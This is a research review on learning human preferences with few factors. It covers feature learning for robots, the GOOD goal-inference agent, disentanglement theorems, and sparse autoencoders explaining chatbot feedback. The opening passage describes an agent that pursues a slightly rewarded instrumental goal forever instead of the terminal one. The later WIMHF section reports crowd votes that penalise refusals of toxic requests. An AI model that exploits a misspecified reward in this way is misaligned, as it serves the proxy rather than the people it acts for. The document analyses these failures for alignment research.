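Even a slight reward for the wrong thing can make an agent pursue it instead of what matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at an instrumental goal or move on to a terminal goal. The instrumental goal is useful only as a step towards something else, and its true reward is −1. The terminal goal has a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in a state with zero reward. If the proxy gives even a small positive reward to the instrumental goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there forever.

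These results qualify the comparison between quiet and the balcony. Wrongly keeping a factor with a small weight does little harm when the options differ only moderately on it, as flats do on balconies. But a robot that can spin ever faster, or collect a small reward indefinitely, can make the difference arbitrarily large, and the loss grows with it. For such a robot, keeping every doubtful factor is no safer than dropping them all. It needs evidence from the unusual situations that its own optimisation would create, which is why Tien and colleagues recommend broader data and repeated rounds of feedback.

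### When no weighting explains a correction

A robot may be able to detect that its list of factors is incomplete. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. The robot's list includes some features of the task, but not the distance to the laptop.

It assumes that people choose a movement τ with a probability proportional to

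exp(β × R(τ)),

where R is the reward under some set of weights. A high β means that people reliably choose movements with high rewards. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each correction. If some weighting of the known features makes the push look sensible, the estimate is high, and the robot adjusts its weights as usual. If no weighting does, the estimate falls below a threshold, and the robot stops and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

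The same test would work for the tenant. Suppose she twice turns down a flat that leads by 3 on every weighting that fits her earlier choices. The model gives those two refusals a probability of 0.2 per cent, while coin flips would give them 25 per cent. Damp would explain the refusals, but so would carelessness. Since a low β could mean either a missing factor or erratic choices, the assistant should ask her what was wrong with the flats before it concludes anything.

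The test also fails when a listed factor can explain the same choices as the missing one. If an assistant can attribute the refusals to old kitchens, it will not ask whether something else caused them.

Once the robot has stopped, the person teaches it the missing feature with feature traces. She moves the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and then guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. Because the feature should weaken along the way, every pair of positions on the path provides a comparison, so a trace with 20 recorded positions gives 190 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot adds it to its list with a weight of zero. The robot then uses the original push, which it can now explain, to update the weight.

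Bobu and colleagues taught a real robot arm six features, including distance from the table and keeping the cup upright. They compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. With ten traces, most learned features closely resembled the true ones, but the network learned only the general shape of one feature, which penalised collisions with two objects and, less strongly, passing between them.

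The robot still needed help to ignore irrelevant information. Its raw data had 27 dimensions for the positions of joints and objects, plus the rotation of the gripper. Training on both together worked badly because of spurious correlations, so Bobu and colleagues gave the network only one or the other. A person who teaches a new factor may therefore first have to say what kind of factor it is.

A longer version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), adds an online study in which non-experts taught features to a simulated arm. Participants found the procedure intuitive and taught usable features. When one feature was missing, teaching it separately led to a reward that generalised better than one learned directly from the raw data. When every feature had to be taught from scratch, the method usually still did better,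 but its advantage was less clear when novices had taught the features. The evidence is therefore stronger for adding one factor to a good list than for building the whole list this way.

### One person's definition of "safe"

A factor can be missing from the list even though everything it depends on is there. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a safe car. To a parent of small children, "safe" may mean air bags and child restraints, while to a driver of fast cars it means brakes and roll bars. The catalogue lists all of these features, but no single "safety" column would suit both buyers.

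They call safety a subjective feature and treat it as an unknown yes/no rule c, built from the catalogue's own features. A car's utility is then

U(x) = r(x) + b × c(x),

where r is the value of its catalogue features, b is a bonus for being safe, and c(x) is 1 if this buyer would call the car safe and 0 if not. The program can ask "Do you consider this car safe?", and each answer rules out some definitions.

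The program learns only as much of the definition as it needs to recommend a flat. Suppose the tenant wants a "homely" flat and would pay £150 a month extra for one. Leaving homeliness aside, if every flat that could still count as homely is at least £150 a month worse for her than the best flat, the program can recommend the best flat without asking her anything more about what "homely" means.

The 2009 paper assumes that the program already knows r and b. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani drop that assumption, so the adversary in the minimax calculation now picks the buyer's weights and her definition together. The program proceeds as follows:

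1. Find the recommendation with the smallest maximum regret, and the weights, definition and rival product that the adversary would use against it.
2. Split that regret into the part that comes from uncertain weights and the part that comes from the uncertain definition.
3. If the weights contribute more, ask the buyer which of the two products she prefers. If the definition contributes more, ask whether one of them satisfies it.
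4. Rule out whatever her answer contradicts, and repeat until the regret is small enough.

Ruling out possibilities is harder than when only the weights are unknown, because a buyer who prefers one car to another may like its catalogue features, or may consider it safe and the other unsafe. The program therefore records what her choice implies about the weights in each case.

Boutilier and colleagues tested this on simulated buyers of products with 20 yes/no features. Each buyer's personal definition combined about three of these features. The maximum regret initially averaged about 60 per cent of the utility that the adversary's product would give, and it halved after about 12 questions. The buyers' actual loss fell much faster, to roughly 2 per cent of the initial regret after 10 questions, so the program often had a good recommendation long before it could prove it was good. It found the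 best product after about 30 questions on average.

Harder definitions, with six or seven features on average, took longer, and the maximum regret after 100 questions was still a sixth of its starting value. Alternating between the two kinds of question was only slightly better than favouring questions about the definition first, and the difference was not significant in the easier setting. Choosing questions by their relevance to the current recommendation mattered more. A standard method for learning the full definition did significantly worse in the harder setting.

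Nobody will answer 100 questions about a flat, but the program might need fewer if it started with more information about its users than the simulation gave it. The simulated buyers also applied their definitions perfectly, while a real tenant may be unsure what she means by "homely". The method can't help with damp, because damp isn't a combination of features that the site records. Boutilier and colleagues exclude factors that the catalogue can't define, such as how a product looks, and suggest handling them with data from other people.

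### Letting a language model add to the list

People can name factors that no catalogue contains, and a language model can write them down. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to preferences that nobody specified in advance. In the original game, the human's hidden parameter θ has a known set of possible values. In the open-universe version, the human has a changing set of goals, and the robot doesn't know how many. The goal "buy cake ingredients" might become "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", with "don't buy dairy" added after a question.

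Their agent, called GOOD (short for "GOals from Open-ended Dialogue"), repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads the latest part of the conversation and proposes new sets of goals.
2. It removes sets that now seem unlikely or out of date.
3. It ranks the remaining sets by how likely they are.
4. It acts on the sets it is sure enough about, or asks another question.

In one version of the ranking step, the model picks the most likely set. In another, it compares pairs of sets, and the program turns the results into a probability distribution for each set's true win rate. The agent acts on a set only if its estimated win rate is at least 85 per cent and the variance is at most 0.02, which three clear wins and no losses are enough to achieve.

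*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier form of GOOD with a test for missing goals that resembles the robot arm's. The language model plays a person with each candidate goal in turn, as well as a person with no stated goal, and the program calculates how probable the user's actual words would be from each. If the candidates are cocoa and noodles and the user asks for "something refreshing", those words are most probable from the person with no stated goal, so the program proposes new goals.

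Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an agent that had access to the same conversation but kept no explicit list of goals. GPT-4o-mini simulated the users from written profiles, ten for grocery shopping and four for a household robot. People and a language model rated the results. The table shows the people's ratings as percentages of the maximum.

| Agent | Groceries | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
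| Full conversation, no list of goals | 65.1 | 43.8 |
| GOOD, ranking by pairwise comparison | 74.8 | 63.5 |
| GOOD, ranking by a single prompt | 76.8 | 61.9 |

GOOD's advantage is larger with the robot, where the other agent often talked at length and then repeated useless actions. Part of the benefit may come from keeping a long conversation organized rather than from finding goals that a fixed list would have missed. With a reasoning model, o4-mini, the single-prompt version did no better on groceries than the agent without a list (78.3 per cent for both, as rated by a language model) and took 43 minutes instead of 4.

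Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between human and language model ratings. Both figures match what correlating the three average scores for each task would give, so they are weak evidence that the model can replace human judges.

GOOD solves the problem of where new factors come from, but it handles their importance crudely. Reward in the open-universe game is the number of active goals the agent satisfies, so a nut allergy counts as much as a taste for tangy frosting unless somebody adds weights. GOOD's ranking doesn't provide those weights, because it measures how likely a person is to have a goal, not how much she cares about it. GOOD can also miss a factor that never comes up. If the tenant doesn't mention her asthma and the language model doesn't ask about damp, damp stays off the list.

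### When the factor is an idea in the person's head

Suppose the tenant says that she wants friendly neighbours. The assistant can write this down, but it can't measure friendliness directly. It can count complaints to the landlord or ask her how friendly the neighbours seemed at the viewing, but neither is what she wants. If the landlord paid the neighbours to smile at her, she would think they were friendlier even though her life in the building would be no better.

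John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, called this the pointers problem in a 2020 essay on LessWrong. He argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, meaning things they believe in and reason about but don't observe directly. An AI that learns from people's judgements sees only their reactions to evidence about those things. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in an obscure country. She doesn't notice the genocide in the pictures, so she ranks the worlds about equally, although she would care enormously if she knew. If the pictures do include mass graves and she objects, the AI may learn only that she prefers genocides to be hidden from her.

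Wentworth argues that an AI may be unable to satisfy the value itself, rather than her estimate of it, because the thing she values may not exist outside her model. Somebody might want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe they are, and it is unclear what an AI should do for her if there are no ghosts. Most cases are less strange. The tenant's idea of a "good area" may combine safety, friendliness and convenience because they went together where she grew up. In a new city, a street may have some of these without the others, and then no single fact about it settles whether it is in a good area in her sense.

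This limits all three ways of adding a factor. Feature traces can teach a robot how far to stay from a laptop, because the robot can calculate that distance from positions it measures. Learning a personal definition works if the catalogue contains the features that the definition is built from. GOOD can store "friendly neighbours" in the tenant's own words, but those words still have to be matched to particular buildings, and a language model may match them differently than she would.

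Whether a person's preferences are sparse can also depend on whose concepts the list of factors uses. A buyer who just wants a safe car cares about one factor, safety. If her definition of safety combines seven catalogue features, a learner restricted to the catalogue has to find all seven and how they interact, so her preferences will look much less sparse in the catalogue's terms than in her own.

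## How does this differ from factored, disentangled and low-rank models?

Whether preferences are sparse depends on the list of factors, as the safe car example shows. Factored utilities, disentangled representations and low-rank models are easy to confuse with sparse preferences because they also build a complicated utility from simpler parts. But they limit different things, and a tenant's preferences can fit any one of them without fitting the others.

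| Model | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse preferences | How many factors one person uses | Which factors other people use |
| Factored utility | Which factors interact | How many factors matter |
| Disentangled representation | How many factors each coordinate tracks | Which coordinates matter to anyone |
| Low-rank preference model | How many patterns of weights people share | How many factors each pattern contains |

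### The same flat in four models

In the sparse model, the tenant's utility is Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ with at most k non-zero weights, and she uses 3 of the 30 factors.

A factored utility divides the factors into small groups, which may overlap, and adds up one function for each group:

U(x) = u₁(factors in group 1) + u₂(factors in group 2) + … + uₘ(factors in group m).

A factored model writes utility as a sum of functions that each depend on a few factors, a structure economists and computer scientists call generalised additive independence. Suppose a tenant judges flats on 30 factors, and likes a fifth-floor flat if the building has a lift but hates it otherwise. Floor and lift then need a shared function, while each of the other 28 factors can have its own. If every factor were a yes/no property, an unrestricted utility would need a separate number for each of about a billion kinds of flat, while the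 factored one would need 60. Unlike a sparse model, the factored model still allows all 30 factors to matter to her.

Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier developed ways to learn factored utilities from small questions. For example, a person can answer a question about floor and lift together, with the other factors held fixed, instead of comparing whole flats. The weighted sum is the extreme case in which every factor is in its own group, so it is fully factored even when none of its weights is zero. A utility can also be sparse without being factored, for example when only three factors matter but all three interact.

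Disentanglement is about the list itself. Suppose the site offers only photographs and free text, and a neural network called an encoder turns each listing into 30 numbers. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, call the learned encoder f̂ disentangled if

f̂(x) = D P f(x),

where f(x) holds the true factors, P changes their order and D rescales each one separately. Daylight may turn up as the seventh number, in minutes instead of hours, but that number contains nothing about noise. The definition leaves open whether daylight matters to the tenant.

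In a low-rank model, every person's weights are a mixture of B shared patterns:

wᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢ_Bv_B.

Each pattern v is a full list of 30 weights, and the numbers a are the amounts of each pattern in person i's mixture. Here are two invented patterns, showing four of the 30 weights in each.

| | Rent | Quiet | Daylight | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1, works at home | −0.8 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
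| Pattern 2, out all day | −1.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Half of each | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 60% of pattern 1, 40% of pattern 2 | −0.96 | +0.54 | +0.44 | +0.06 |

Mixing the two patterns equally gives our tenant's weights. If the assistant already has both patterns, and her shares of the two add up to 1, it only needs to learn one number about her. But the balcony gets zero weight only because the two patterns happen to cancel there, and the other 26 factors would have to cancel in the same way. A slightly different mixture would give her a small weight on nearly every factor.

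Sparse preferences need not be low-rank either. If 30 tenants each care about a single factor, and no two care about the same one, their preferences are as sparse as possible, yet fitting them all takes 30 patterns. Conversely, if every tenant has the same nonzero weights on all 30 factors, one pattern fits everyone, but no tenant's preferences are sparse.

### Do people share a few patterns?

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested the low-rank assumption on people's choices between language model responses. A frozen reward model describes each response with 4,096 numbers. A learned matrix converts these into B scores, one for each shared pattern. Each person's mixture, a set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, combines the scores into one reward. LoRe learns the patterns from many people, then keeps them fixed and fits only the mixture for each new person.

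The table shows how often the method predicted new people's choices correctly, compared with a single reward function for everyone.

| Data | Examples from each new person | One reward for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, 1,000 simulated people with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 20 people | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, 643 people from an international survey | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

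The simulated people were built as mixtures of ten reward models, so the first row shows only that LoRe can find shared patterns when they exist. The other two rows use data from real people. The gain on PRISM is large given only about four examples per person, and two rival personalisation methods did worse there than the single reward. Accuracy also kept rising as LoRe was given more of each new person's choices, which suggests that the mixtures capture something about individuals. These results don't show how many factors a person cares about, because each pattern can draw on all 4,096 numbers.

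Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, get their patterns without training a reward for each one. They take 550,000 pairs of responses, subtract the internal vector of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, and apply principal component analysis to the differences. This method finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A person's weights are a mixture of these directions:

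w = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + k_dv_d.

In the smaller model, d is 2,048. A mixture of all 2,048 directions can produce any weights, so the model is low-rank only if it keeps just the first few directions. It also isn't sparse, because everyone uses every direction at least slightly. The share kᵢ is proportional to exp(−Lᵢ), which is never zero, where Lᵢ measures how badly direction i predicts the person's choices.

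Some directions match recognisable tastes. One of the first 100 identified the more humorous response 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for a single trained reward. Choosing the best of 100 inflates this figure, but luck can't explain it, because if all 100 directions were no better than chance, the best would score about 64 per cent on 80 examples. The same direction was also joint best at recognising user-friendliness, so a direction can predict two tastes well without separating them.

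### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the factors

Suppose only quiet and daylight vary between flats, both on a common scale. An encoder might report them directly, or it might report two mixtures:

first coordinate = 0.71 × (quiet − daylight)
second coordinate = 0.71 × (quiet + daylight).

This rotates the two axes by 45 degrees. A person who cares only about quiet has weights (1, 0) on the original axes and (0.71, 0.71) on the rotated ones. On the original axes, a flat that scores 2 for quiet and 1 for daylight has a utility of 2 to her. On the rotated axes, the flat's coordinates are 0.71 and 2.12, and its utility is still 2 (0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12, allowing for rounding). Every flat's utility stays the same in this way, so the predicted choices don't change.

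Lachapelle and colleagues prove more generally that if two encoders differ only by a reversible linear mixing of their coordinates, fitting weights by maximum likelihood gives exactly the same predictions with either. More data from the same person doesn't help, because both encoders fit all of it equally well. The ambiguity remains even when quiet and daylight vary independently, unlike the earlier problem of rent and floor area, where the listings never separated the two factors.

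Principal component analysis doesn't resolve this, because it chooses its axes by how the options vary, regardless of which properties people care about one at a time. If two factors on a common scale are correlated at all, it picks axes at exactly 45 degrees to them, because the flats vary most along the factors' sum or difference.

The choice of axes matters a great deal to a sparse learner with little data, though it makes no difference to a perfect fit. A random rotation of 30 coordinates turns the tenant's three non-zero weights into 30. Lachapelle and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation with 100 factors, five of which mattered. They fitted weights with an ℓ1 penalty, once on the true factors and once on a random rotation of them. With 25 labelled examples, the learner on the true factors explained over half of the variation in the labels, while the learner on the rotated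 factors explained almost none. The first reached its best accuracy after 50 examples and the second after 150. The advantage of using the true factors was much smaller when 80 of the 100 mattered.

### How different people reveal the original factors

If each person cares about only a few factors, we can identify the original axes from many people's choices, though not from one person's. Comparing four people on the two sets of axes illustrates this.

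| Person cares about | Original weights | Non-zero | Rotated weights | Non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet only | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 |
| Daylight only | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2 |
| Both, quiet twice as much | (1, 0.5) | 2 | (0.35, 1.06) | 2 |
| Both, exactly equally | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1 |

There are six non-zero weights on the original axes and seven on the rotated ones. Only the last person needs fewer non-zero weights on the rotated axes, and only because her two weights on the original axes are exactly equal.

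Lachapelle and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They write about prediction tasks that share one encoder, each with its own weights, and a person's choices can play the part of a task. The learner looks for an encoder and a set of weights for each task that fit the data as well as possible, using no more non-zero weights in any task than the true weights have. The theorem says that every such encoder is disentangled, provided that the encoders considered are continuous and five assumptions hold. For tenants, they amount to the following:

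- The probabilities of a person's choices determine the utility differences behind them, as they do under the Bradley-Terry rule.
- No factor is an exact weighted sum of the others across all flats.
- With m factors, there are m people whose weights can't be built from fewer than m patterns.
- Among people with the same relevant set, the weights vary freely. No exact relation between them, such as "quiet counts as much as daylight", holds for a noticeable share of people.
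- For any two factors, somebody cares about the first and not the second, and somebody else cares about the second and not the first.

Unlike many other methods for finding factors, this one doesn't require the factors to be independent, so quiet flats may also tend to be bright.

The proof has four steps:

1. A perfect fit and the first three assumptions imply that the learned coordinates are a reversible linear mixing of the true factors. A person's weight on each learned coordinate is then a fixed combination of her true weights.
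2. By the fourth assumption, those true weights almost never cancel. If she cares about any factor in the combination, her weight on the learned coordinate is non-zero.
3. Because the mixing is reversible, each true factor can be paired with a learned coordinate whose combination includes it. Everyone therefore needs at least as many non-zero weights on the learned coordinates as on the true factors.
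4. The learner may not use more than that, so the coordinate paired with quiet must have zero weight for everyone who doesn't care about quiet. By the fifth assumption, these people between them care about every other factor. None of those factors can be part of the combination, which leaves only quiet.

The theorem applies to comparisons as well as to scores. For a comparison, the label is the person's choice between two flats, and the input is the difference between the flats' coordinates. The encoder might still add a constant to a coordinate, but the constant cancels in the difference.

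The theorem is much further from practice in how much data it assumes: infinitely many people and unlimited choices from each. The requirement for varied relevant sets is less demanding by itself. If each of 30 factors matters to a tenant with probability 0.1, independently of the others, Lachapelle and colleagues' formula puts the chance that the fifth assumption fails among T tenants at no more than

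30 × 29 × 0.91ᵀ,

which falls below 5 per cent at 104 tenants. Finding the factors from the choices of 104 people would still take far more than four choices each.

### Tests on images

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. Six factors vary: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. For each task, they picked relevant factors at random, each with probability one half, and gave them random weights. They labelled 50 pictures with the weighted sum of these factors plus noise. They trained the encoder only on pictures and labels, and kept generating new tasks during training. They replaced the theorem's limit, which is impractical to compute, with an ℓ1 penalty on each task's weights.

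To score an encoder, they matched each learned coordinate with one true factor and averaged the correlations, so that 1 is perfect.

| Correlation between the true factors | Penalty on the weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.63 |
| 0 | ℓ1 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | Squared weights | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | ℓ1 | 0.96 |

A penalty on squared weights shrinks them but doesn't favour zeros, and rotating the axes leaves the penalty unchanged. Independent component analysis, an older way to separate mixed signals, did much worse when the true factors were strongly correlated, because it assumes they are independent.

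In another test, many weights were close to zero, but none were exactly zero in any task. The scores barely changed. This is encouraging because the transport surveys suggest that many factors people seem to ignore actually matter to them a little.

The ℓ1 scores are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true factors. Accuracy on new pictures would not have helped them choose, since nearly every encoder predicted the labels well, whether or not it was disentangled. Someone training an encoder on tenants' choices would not know the true factors, and could not use accuracy to choose the penalty strength either.

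Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, deal with a second practical problem, which is that nobody knows how many factors there are. If an encoder has spare coordinates, it can record daylight twice. One group of tasks can then use the first copy and another group the second, and every task still looks sparse. Fumero and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that encourages tasks to reuse coordinates:

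penalty = α × (average size of the weights) + β × (entropy of how total weight is spread over the coordinates).

If three factors are equally important and each has one coordinate, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If one factor is split evenly between two coordinates, the entropy rises to 1.92 bits, so the second penalty discourages duplicates.

They tested this on DSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, with 18 tasks that each depended on two factors. The encoder had six coordinates for three true factors. Its disentanglement score, out of 100, was 27.8 without penalties, 71.9 with the sparsity penalty alone and 98.8 with both penalties. When β was above 0.25, the tasks used too few coordinates and the factors merged again.

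In a separate experiment with randomly drawn tasks, they compared the same network with and without the two penalties on four sets of images.

| Images | Score without penalties | Score with both | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSprites | 16.6 | 69.9 | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| 3D Shapes | 44.4 | 87.7 | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| SmallNORB (toys) | 16.5 | 55.8 | 96.1% | 95.6% |
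| Cars | 60.5 | 92.3 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The scores rise by between 32 and 53 points while accuracy hardly moves, which is the rotation problem in practice.

Fumero and colleagues also tried the method on real data, including photographs of birds in which the background can mislead a classifier. Average accuracy on these photographs rose from 81.3 to 90.5 per cent. This shows that the features are useful, but it doesn't show that each one matches a single factor. They point out that nobody can measure disentanglement directly on real data, and that a single set of true factors may not exist. There may be no such set for the tenant's idea of a "good area".

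### When factors stay mixed

If everyone who cares about quiet also cares about daylight, and vice versa, no one's relevant set contains only one of the two. Any mixture of quiet and daylight then needs as many non-zero weights as the original factors. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on 3D Shapes by making the six factors matter only in fixed pairs. The scores fell but stayed reasonably high. When all six factors mattered in every task, the ℓ1 penalty did poorly, worse even than the penalty on squared weights.

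A factor that matters to everyone, as rent probably does, also causes trouble, because the encoder can mix it into another factor without making the weights less sparse. Suppose the encoder learns a coordinate equal to quiet plus rent in hundreds of pounds. Our tenant's weights of −1.0 on rent and +0.5 on quiet become −1.5 on rent and +0.5 on the mixed coordinate. She still has the same number of non-zero weights, and so does a tenant who doesn't care about quiet, because both already had a weight on rent. The predictions don't change either. But an assistant that took the mixed coordinate for quiet would treat a rent increase as making a flat quieter. The simplest remedy is to give the encoder the factors that the site already records, such as rent, and have it learn only the rest.

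Exact ratios between weights can also prevent the factors from being identified. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with three factors in which everyone cares about exactly two, always equally. For any two factors, somebody cares about one and not the other, so the relevant sets are varied enough. Yet they construct coordinates that mix the factors, and each person still needs only two non-zero weights. Real people's weights are unlikely to be exactly equal, but a simulation that gives every relevant factor the same weight would create this problem by accident.

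### Combining the assumptions

Sparsity and factoring combine easily. The tenant who likes high floors only when there is a lift may care only about rent, quiet, and the combination of floor and lift. Three group functions in her utility then matter, and the others are constant. The learner needs one inclusion probability for the floor and lift pair instead of a separate one for each.

Strict low rank conflicts with the theorem's third assumption. If two patterns generated everyone's weights, no 30 people could have the variety that the assumption requires. Choices would then reveal only two combinations of the 30 factors, however many people took part. LoRe can predict choices well in such a population, but it can't recover the separate factors behind them.

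People can share structure in a looser way, as they do in CAPE, where a hidden user type links the criteria in sparse profiles. Given the type z, Bose and colleagues treat a person's preferences on the different criteria as independent:

P(profile | z) = the product over all criteria c of P(preference on c | z).

The type changes how likely a factor is to matter but doesn't fix anyone's weights. Two home workers can therefore care about different factors, and the population can still be as varied as the theorem requires.

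Suppose that knowing the tenant works from home narrows the likely factors from 30 to eight. There are 56 ways to choose three factors out of eight, compared with 4,060 out of 30, so the minimum number of yes/no answers needed to identify her three factors falls from 12 to six, plus any needed to learn whether she works from home. The assistant should still give the other 22 factors a small inclusion probability, in case she cares mostly about something unusual for a home worker, such as the walk to the tram.

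## Can sparse features found by language models supply the list of factors?

Somebody usually has to write the list of candidate factors, though it can also come from goals that people mention in conversation or from the choices of many people who care about different factors. Language models may offer another source. A model that can write about flats represents noise, damp and daylight in its internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate those vectors into features that people can interpret, and these features could serve as candidate factors.

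### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy the internal vectors of a larger one. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, describe the standard version:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The encoder (first line) turns the vector x into a longer list of feature strengths, f. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches those features off. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximate copy of x. These directions form the dictionary. In the loss, the first term penalises differences between x and x̂, and the second is an ℓ1 penalty on the feature strengths rather than on a person's weights. Other versions keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

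Suppose a vector has two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions: quiet (1, 0), daylight (0, 1) and balcony (0.6, 0.8). A listing that mentions only a balcony, with strength 5, has the vector (3, 4). The network could reproduce this vector exactly as 3 of quiet plus 4 of daylight, or as 5 of balcony. The strengths add up to 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so the penalty favours balcony, which is correct. But a quiet, bright flat with no balcony could have the same vector, and the network would then wrongly represent it as having a balcony.

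### Active in the text or important to the person

If the features serve as candidate factors, the tenant's utility for a listing is Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ, where fⱼ is the strength of feature j in the listing and wⱼ is her weight on it. The autoencoder's penalty makes f sparse, so each listing has few active features. Sparse preferences require w to be sparse, but the autoencoder's training doesn't involve w. Every listing could have only four active features while the tenant cares about hundreds of features across all the listings.

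Sparse features can make her preferences look sparser than they are. Suppose the dictionary has 32 features and any two listings differ on four of them. If she cares about all 32, each choice still depends on only four. If she cares about just three, and all features are equally common and independent, 66 per cent of the pairs don't differ on any of those three, so we can't learn what she likes from her choices within those pairs.

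### Finding the features that predict choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use a sparse autoencoder to explain choices between chatbot responses. Their method, WIMHF, works as follows:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train an autoencoder on the differences, with 32 features and an average of four active per pair. A feature is positive if the first response has more of a property and negative if the second does.
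3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the difference in words. Test the description on 300 other pairs, and discard it if it doesn't significantly match the feature.
4. Use logistic regression to find out which features predict people's choices, holding the length of the responses constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. The table covers the five they analyse most closely and compares the method's AUC with that of a reward model trained on the same choices. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which the first response won than to one in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5.

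| Dataset | Reward model | Sparse features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes on chatbot answers | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Reddit comments | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |

On average, the features capture 67 per cent of the reward model's gain and 84 per cent of the gain available from the full embeddings. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, makes a stronger claim about sparsity, reporting that across six datasets, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings could predict.

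This is good evidence that a short list of factors can explain much of what annotators agree on, but weaker evidence about individuals, because the regressions pool everyone's choices. If half of all tenants like high floors and the other half dislike them equally, a pooled regression gives floor height a weight of zero, even though every tenant cares about it.

A dataset can't show whether people care about a property that doesn't vary within its pairs, as with the tenant's equally quiet flats. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses come from one model, which the dataset's designers prompted for diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. The first three steps don't use people's choices, so a designer can check what a set of comparisons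 can measure before paying anyone to answer it.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they chose a response, and their explanations give some independent support. A language model classified 60 per cent of 5,000 explanations as mentioning at least one of the four active features, compared with 33 per cent for four random inactive ones. This measure ignores whether the annotator liked or disliked the feature, so praise for a list and a complaint about one would both count as a match.

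### Preferences that nobody meant to teach

The table shows how much some features change a response's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
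| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Answers with a joke | +3 |

Most of the refusals on LMArena were appropriate responses to toxic requests, but users voted for the chatbot that complied. A model trained on the HH-RLHF choices gets less reward for asking clarifying questions, which matters for any assistant that has to learn preferences by asking. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes the datasets trains on contradictory signals.

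The sustainability result shows that a feature can predict people's choices without being something they care about. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues found in the examples that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Someone who asked how to build a website, for instance, was told to consider a host that runs on renewable energy. People probably disliked the irrelevance. An assistant that interpreted the weight as a dislike of sustainability itself might hide well-insulated flats from a tenant who worries about heating bills.

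Readable features make some errors easy to correct. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (random guessing would score 25), without a significant loss on other tests. The same correction moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points in LMArena's ranking. The method found the pattern in these votes, but the researchers had to decide that the votes were wrong.

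### From the crowd to one person

Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much each feature's weight varies between people. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied by far the most. The average annotator preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

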